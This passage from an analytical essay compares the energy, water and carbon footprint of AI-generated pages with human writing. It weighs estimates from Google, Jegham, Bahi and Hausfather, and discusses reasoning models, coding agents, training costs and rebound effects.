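Another approach is to count only the writer's brain and leave out the computer. *More than MACs* (2025) divides the brain's energy use by the speed of speech, 100 to 300 words a minute, and gets a median of 6 joules per word. By its estimates, language models on recent Nvidia chips use less than that. But people speak faster than they write, so using speech favors the human. Six joules per word at 200 words a minute means the brain uses 20 watts. At Mark Twain's writing speed of 300 words an hour, the same brain uses 240 joules per word, or 0.033 kilowatt-hours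 for the page, which is 1.7 times the model's 0.0195. Neither estimate includes the energy needed to grow and transport the writer's food.

Other assessments of AI's environmental impact show the same sensitivity. In *Beyond Counting Carbon*, Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for assessing AI's direct and indirect carbon impacts and identified principles that most established frameworks share. When they recalculated a published case study to follow those principles, the result changed considerably. They conclude that current frameworks aren't accurate enough to inform decisions about AI's environmental impact.

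### Pages of equal quality

All the ratios in the table assume that one page from the model replaces one page from the writer. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's text is good enough for the task. Pauliuk thought this reasonable for some texts but not for all, and noted that either the AI or the human can produce the worse text. He also doubted that one page replaces one page. People generate several AI drafts because each takes little effort, and then choose one, whereas a human writing speed averaged over long periods already includes corrections and false starts. The 2024 paper doesn't address this objection.

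The paper's own method shows how much the objection matters. At 500 watts, the energy for one model page equals 2.3 minutes of the American writer's time. Suppose she generates five drafts and spends 15 minutes choosing one and correcting it. The drafts add the equivalent of 11.5 minutes, for a total of 26.5, compared with 100 minutes to write the page without the model. The energy ratio falls from 44 to less than 4. For the Indian writer, whose share of home electricity is much smaller, the five drafts alone would use more energy than writing the page without the model.

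Most of the American's total now comes from the 15 minutes she spends on the page. Once we count the impact of the writer's life, the time she spends working limits the model's advantage, however efficient the model is. If checking and rewriting take half as long as writing from scratch, the ratio can't exceed 2.

Programming allows a stricter comparison, because tests can show whether a program works. An analyst can divide the energy for all of a model's attempts by the number of tasks it solves, so that failed attempts raise the energy per solved task. But analysts usually have to estimate the energy, because the companies that sell access to models generally don't publish detailed data. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates electricity per output token from the power use of known GPU and server configurations.

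Two correct programs can still differ in quality, including how much energy they take to run. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models on 878 programming problems and compared the energy needed to run their correct solutions with that of reference solutions written by people. On some kinds of problem, including dynamic programming (which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems), the models' code could use significantly more energy. The models did relatively better on others, such as binary search. An average programmer might not match the reference solutions either. But the extra energy used to run a program can be larger than the energy used to write it. A program that wastes one joule per run wastes 0.28 kilowatt-hours over a million runs, as much as the model uses to write 14 pages.

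Many programmers work with a model all day. Hunner (2026) cites another developer, Simon Couch, who estimates that his heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes about 1,300 watt-hours a day. That is 40 times what a 4-watt laptop uses in eight hours, and about a third of the 4,100 watt-hours that Ren and colleagues' method would assign to an American for the same working day. By that method, Couch would have to do about a third more work each day before the footprint of each piece began to fall.

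## What later measurements and total use show

Ren and colleagues assign 850 watt-hours to a page by an American writer and 66 watt-hours to a page by an Indian writer. A model that needs more than 66 watt-hours per page uses more energy than the Indian writer, and they warned that larger models might do so. They put Llama-3-70B at 19.5 watt-hours. Companies and outside researchers have since published estimates for many newer models, but mostly per chat reply rather than per page.

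### Chat replies

Google has published the most detailed company figure. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They report that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, processors and memory 0.06, and idle backup machines and building overhead 0.02 each. The figure excludes training, external networks and users' own devices.

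An American's page would equal about 3,500 of these prompts, and an Indian's about 275. But the median prompt can't be treated as a 500-word page, because many prompts need only a sentence or two in reply and Google gives no lengths. Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. It averages the energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. It chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would dominate an ordinary average. The method is reasonable for describing typical use, but multiplying the result by the number of prompts won't give total energy use.

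*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimates the size of that error by simulating AI use at Australian universities. In the model, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the energy, and one visible prompt can set off several hidden model calls. Multiplying the energy of a typical request by the number of visible prompts therefore gives a total about 3.4 times too low today, and about 15 times too low in a 2030 scenario with heavy use. The estimated total for a university with 20,000 students is still small, at 17.3 megawatt-hours a year (with a range of 3.1 to 47.1). That is about 0.87 kilowatt-hours per student, roughly what Ren and colleagues assign to an American writing one page. In the 2030 scenario, it rises to the equivalent of about 17 pages per student.

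*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for replies closer to a page in length. They took published data on how fast 30 commercial models reply, inferred what hardware each runs on, and multiplied the time by the power. They estimate that a short GPT-4o query, with 300 tokens of output, uses 0.42 watt-hours. A page needs about 667 tokens, which falls between this and their medium setting of 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, derives 2.3 watt-hours for the medium setting from their results. The least certain assumption is that eight requests share the hardware at any time. At the same speed, 16 requests would halve the estimate and four would double it.

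At 2.3 watt-hours, a page takes about an eighth of the energy Ren and colleagues assumed, and close to the 2.5 watt-hours implied by the speed of the server in *DynamoLLM*, the source of their energy figure. Benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B, the successor to their "typical" model, also give similar figures. Elsworth and colleagues compare two of these benchmarks, which work out to about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. Doubling the higher figure to cover the rest of the server and the building gives 3.4 watt-hours. The benchmark replies may be shorter than a page, but the energy figure Ren and colleagues borrowed was probably several times too high. For an ordinary chat model, the energy ratio is then in the hundreds for an American writer and roughly 20 to 30 for an Indian one.

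Later figures better support the conversion from GPU electricity to data center electricity. Ren and colleagues multiply GPU electricity by a total factor of 1.95. Google's measurements imply 1.72, including idle machines, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, use 2.09 for the data center where they trained their own models.

### Ren's objections to Google's figures

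In August 2025, Ren told The Verge of Google's study, "They're just hiding the critical information," as Calma reported in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. He mainly objected that Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters of water per prompt leaves out the water that power plants use. He also objected to Google comparing this figure with his own earlier estimates, which include that water.

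The 2024 paper's rate for power plants, 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour, adds about 0.75 milliliters to the median prompt, for a total of 1.0 milliliter. That is nearly four times Google's figure, so Ren is right that Google's figure left out most of the water. The corrected total is still about one-seventeenth of the 16.9 milliliters that he and Li had estimated for a GPT-3 request at average U.S. rates. Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, objects in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that The Verge's headline reinforces a belief that chatbots add significantly to a person's water footprint. On these numbers they don't, since the American writer's page takes 5.7 liters, enough for more than 5,000 median prompts.

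Ren's second objection is that Google reports only market-based carbon emissions, which give a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. He wanted location-based emissions as well, which reflect the grids that supply the data centers. By Google's factors for 2024, this would raise the electricity emissions of the median prompt from 0.023 to 0.083 grams. The 2024 paper uses the average U.S. grid, so it should be compared with the larger figure. Google adds about 0.010 grams, or 12% of the location-based figure, for making the hardware and for other emissions unrelated to purchased electricity. Ren and colleagues had doubled the model's carbon to cover manufacture, which now looks like an assumption that strongly favors the human.

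He also criticized Google for comparing a median with averages from earlier work, and for not giving the length of the median prompt in words or tokens. Without that length, readers cannot convert Google's figure into pages.

Later figures for on-site cooling water vary widely around the 2024 paper's value of 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour. Google reports 1.15, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren co-wrote, lists values from 0.06 to 1.36 for U.S. data center operators. Raising the value from 0.06 to 1.36 lowers the ratio of an American writer's water use to Llama-3-70B's only from 46 to 34, because power plants account for most of the model's water use.

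### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models generate long intermediate text before they answer, so the visible page is only part of their output. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers estimated that a typical query to a very large model uses 0.31 watt-hours and one 15 times as long uses 3.91. Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34, but nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues.

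Long prompts also use a lot of energy. Jegham and colleagues estimate more than 33 watt-hours per request for OpenAI's o3 and for DeepSeek-R1 when the input is 10,000 tokens and the output 1,500. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses almost the same number, 33.8, for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The energy attributed to an Indian writer for one page would cover only two such requests, so a second draft would eliminate the model's advantage.

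Agents can go well past that point. An agent receives a goal and calls a model many times, rereading a growing record of its work at each step. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used the logs of his own coding agent to estimate its electricity use, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). His median task took about 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. (Fast Company Middle East printed this as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too much.)

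The table divides each writer's energy for a page by the energy for one use of a model. A value below 1 means the model uses more energy.

| Use of a model | Energy (Wh) | U.S. writer's page ÷ use | Indian writer's page ÷ use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | 3,500 | 275 |
| Short GPT-4o query (Jegham and colleagues) | 0.42 | 2,000 | 160 |
| Reply of about 1,000 tokens (Bahi) | 2.3 | 370 | 29 |
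| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 | 180 | 14 |
| Llama-3-70B page (Ren and colleagues) | 19.5 | 44 | 3.4 |
| Long prompt to o3 or DeepSeek-R1 (Jegham and colleagues) | 33 | 26 | 2.0 |
| One task for a coding agent (Bahi, from Hausfather) | 150 | 5.7 | 0.44 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because nobody needs a coding agent to write one page, and a delegated task may replace hours of work. It is better to compare energy use with the time saved. Ren and colleagues' method attributes 150 watt-hours to an American over about 18 minutes and to an Indian over 3.8 hours. An agent's task that uses this much energy has to save more than that amount of time to use less energy than the person. Many coding tasks would save an American developer 18 minutes, but far fewer would save an Indian developer 3.8 hours.

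Bahi's reference value for a full day of agent use is 2,150 watt-hours per developer, well above Simon Couch's 1,300. By Ren and colleagues' method, Bahi's value means that an American would have to do about 1.5 times as much work to keep the energy per piece of work from rising. An Indian, whose eight-hour day accounts for only 320 watt-hours, would have to do nearly eight times as much. The warning about India was therefore justified for agents, but not for ordinary chat.

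These agent figures are rough because they come from two people's logs, and both analysts estimated the energy per token instead of measuring it. The estimates depend heavily on the energy needed to reread stored context. No provider discloses this figure, and Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy for fresh input. Small agents use far less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) measured two on consumer devices and found that a failed attempt at a difficult web question took about 0.1 watt-hours with one and 0.35 with the other. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) adds the energy of failures like these to the energy of the tasks an agent completes.

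None of these figures include the energy spent creating the model. Morrison and colleagues measured that energy for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the computing, so counting only the final training runs would understate the total about fivefold. The later stages of training took 17 times as much energy for the larger reasoning model as for its ordinary counterpart. Studies usually leave out development work such as experiments and failed runs. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 studies and reports, found that most concentrate on training and inference.

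This weakens Ren and colleagues' suggestion that their margin for manufacture can also cover training. If Meta's development work were proportionally as large, Llama 3 would need to write about 13 billion pages to offset it, not 2.6 billion. If each page takes 2.5 watt-hours, the margin shrinks and the number rises to about 100 billion pages. ChatGPT would handle that many messages in only about 100 days at the rate of a billion a day that OpenAI reported in December 2024, but few models have that many users.

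### From a cheaper page to a smaller total

A lower footprint per page reduces the total footprint only if people don't produce enough extra pages to cancel the savings. Ren and colleagues expect people and models to share work in new ways, and they say the total could grow because of the rebound effect.

The increase in writing that would cancel the energy saving depends on what the writer stops using. By Ren et al.'s method, total energy use stays lower until people produce 44 times as many pages. If the writer switches off only a 50-watt computer, that limit falls to 4.3 times. If the model uses 2.5 watt-hours a page instead of 19.5, the two limits rise to about 340 and 33 times.

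The price of a page gives some idea of whether such growth is plausible. In the 2024 paper, the model's page costs an American employer 1/150 as much as the writer's. If demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, that price cut multiplies the number of pages by 150^*e*. Total energy rises if 150^*e* is greater than 44, which requires an elasticity above about 0.76, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the number of pages by about 0.76%. At 2.5 watt-hours a page, the threshold is about 1.2. Neither value is extreme, so total energy could rise even if the writer's page takes hundreds of times as much energy as the model's.

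Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, give the fullest version of the argument. They start from Jevons' paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as engines became more efficient. They accept that replacing an older product with AI is probably good for the environment in itself, since nobody has to make the equipment and supplies for the original task, but note that researchers seldom compare the two directly. They then describe how the gain can disappear. Cheaper AI attracts more use, people spend the money saved on other goods and fill the time saved with other activities, and AI-targeted advertising encourages them to buy more.

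Their main evidence about AI is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Efficiency did not stop the growth, but it may not have caused it either, since demand might have risen anyway as the models improved. They also acknowledge that similar alarms about computing in the early 2000s proved wrong.

Google's figures have the same limitation. The energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but Calma reports that emissions from the whole company, including its other products, rose 11% in the latest year and 51% from 2019. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024, even though the company used more electricity.

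Data centers' total electricity use is growing. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their use had grown by 12% a year since 2017. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that they will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31%, and more than 1,200 by 2030. Such forecasts can be far off. Brookings also cites an estimate of nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours for 2026, almost twice Gartner's current forecast.

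Ordinary chat accounts for very little of this. A billion short answers a day, at 0.34 watt-hours each, draw about 14 megawatts, or 0.02% of the average power that Gartner's forecast implies. The growth of data centers is therefore weak evidence against the comparison for a single page. Agents could account for far more. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave coding agents ten tasks a day and also got 20 short answers, the total would be about as much power as all the world's data centers need in 2026.

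The difficulty with water is often timing. Han and colleagues project that U.S. data centers could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, about 1% of what public water systems supply. But a data center's use on the hottest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten. If water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. In Newton County, Georgia, where 6 million gallons a day was requested for a new data center, a water official said, "we just don't have the water."

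Han and colleagues leave out power-plant water because little of it comes from drinking-water systems. Ren had criticized Google for the same omission, but the two positions are consistent because Google was reporting the footprint of a prompt, whereas Han and colleagues were estimating the strain on local supplies. The 2024 paper's water ratio, however, compares total liters regardless of where and when the water is used, so a model can use 40 times less water per page than a writer and still run in a town that is short of water in July.

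Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Data, Power and Emissions*, study the spread of AI and emissions in 722 U.S. commuting zones, or local labor markets, from 2002 to 2022. They measure the spread of AI by employment in 13 computing occupations. Since a local boom could raise both computing jobs and emissions, they predict each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and national trends in those industries. Emissions grew faster in the more exposed zones, mainly because their economies grew more. Power plants near data centers also relied more on fossil fuels. They estimate that the average zone's emissions would have fallen by 34.3% without AI, instead of 25%.

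They caution against reading this as a national effect, because the method only compares places with one another. Their measure of AI also includes software developers and network administrators, so it captures the digital economy in general, and the data end before most use of language models. The study doesn't follow individual firms, so it can't show whether a company that adopts AI cuts its own emissions. It is still an example of growth in output outweighing any savings, so a lower impact per page may not mean a lower total impact.

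Research is a more direct example of people and models sharing a task. Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño (2026), in *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research*, cite evidence that researchers who use generative AI publish more, and argue that AI-written code can lead them to run analyses they would otherwise skip. In their own experiment, adding general "green" language to the prompts had no reliable effect on the emissions from running the code, but adding specific limits and rules about when to stop reduced those emissions substantially, with equivalent results. They did not count the energy the model used to write the code.

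Estimating the combined effect across an economy is harder still. Koomey (2026) writes in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* that doing so may require new kinds of large-scale economic models, because current ones don't represent changes in technology in enough detail.
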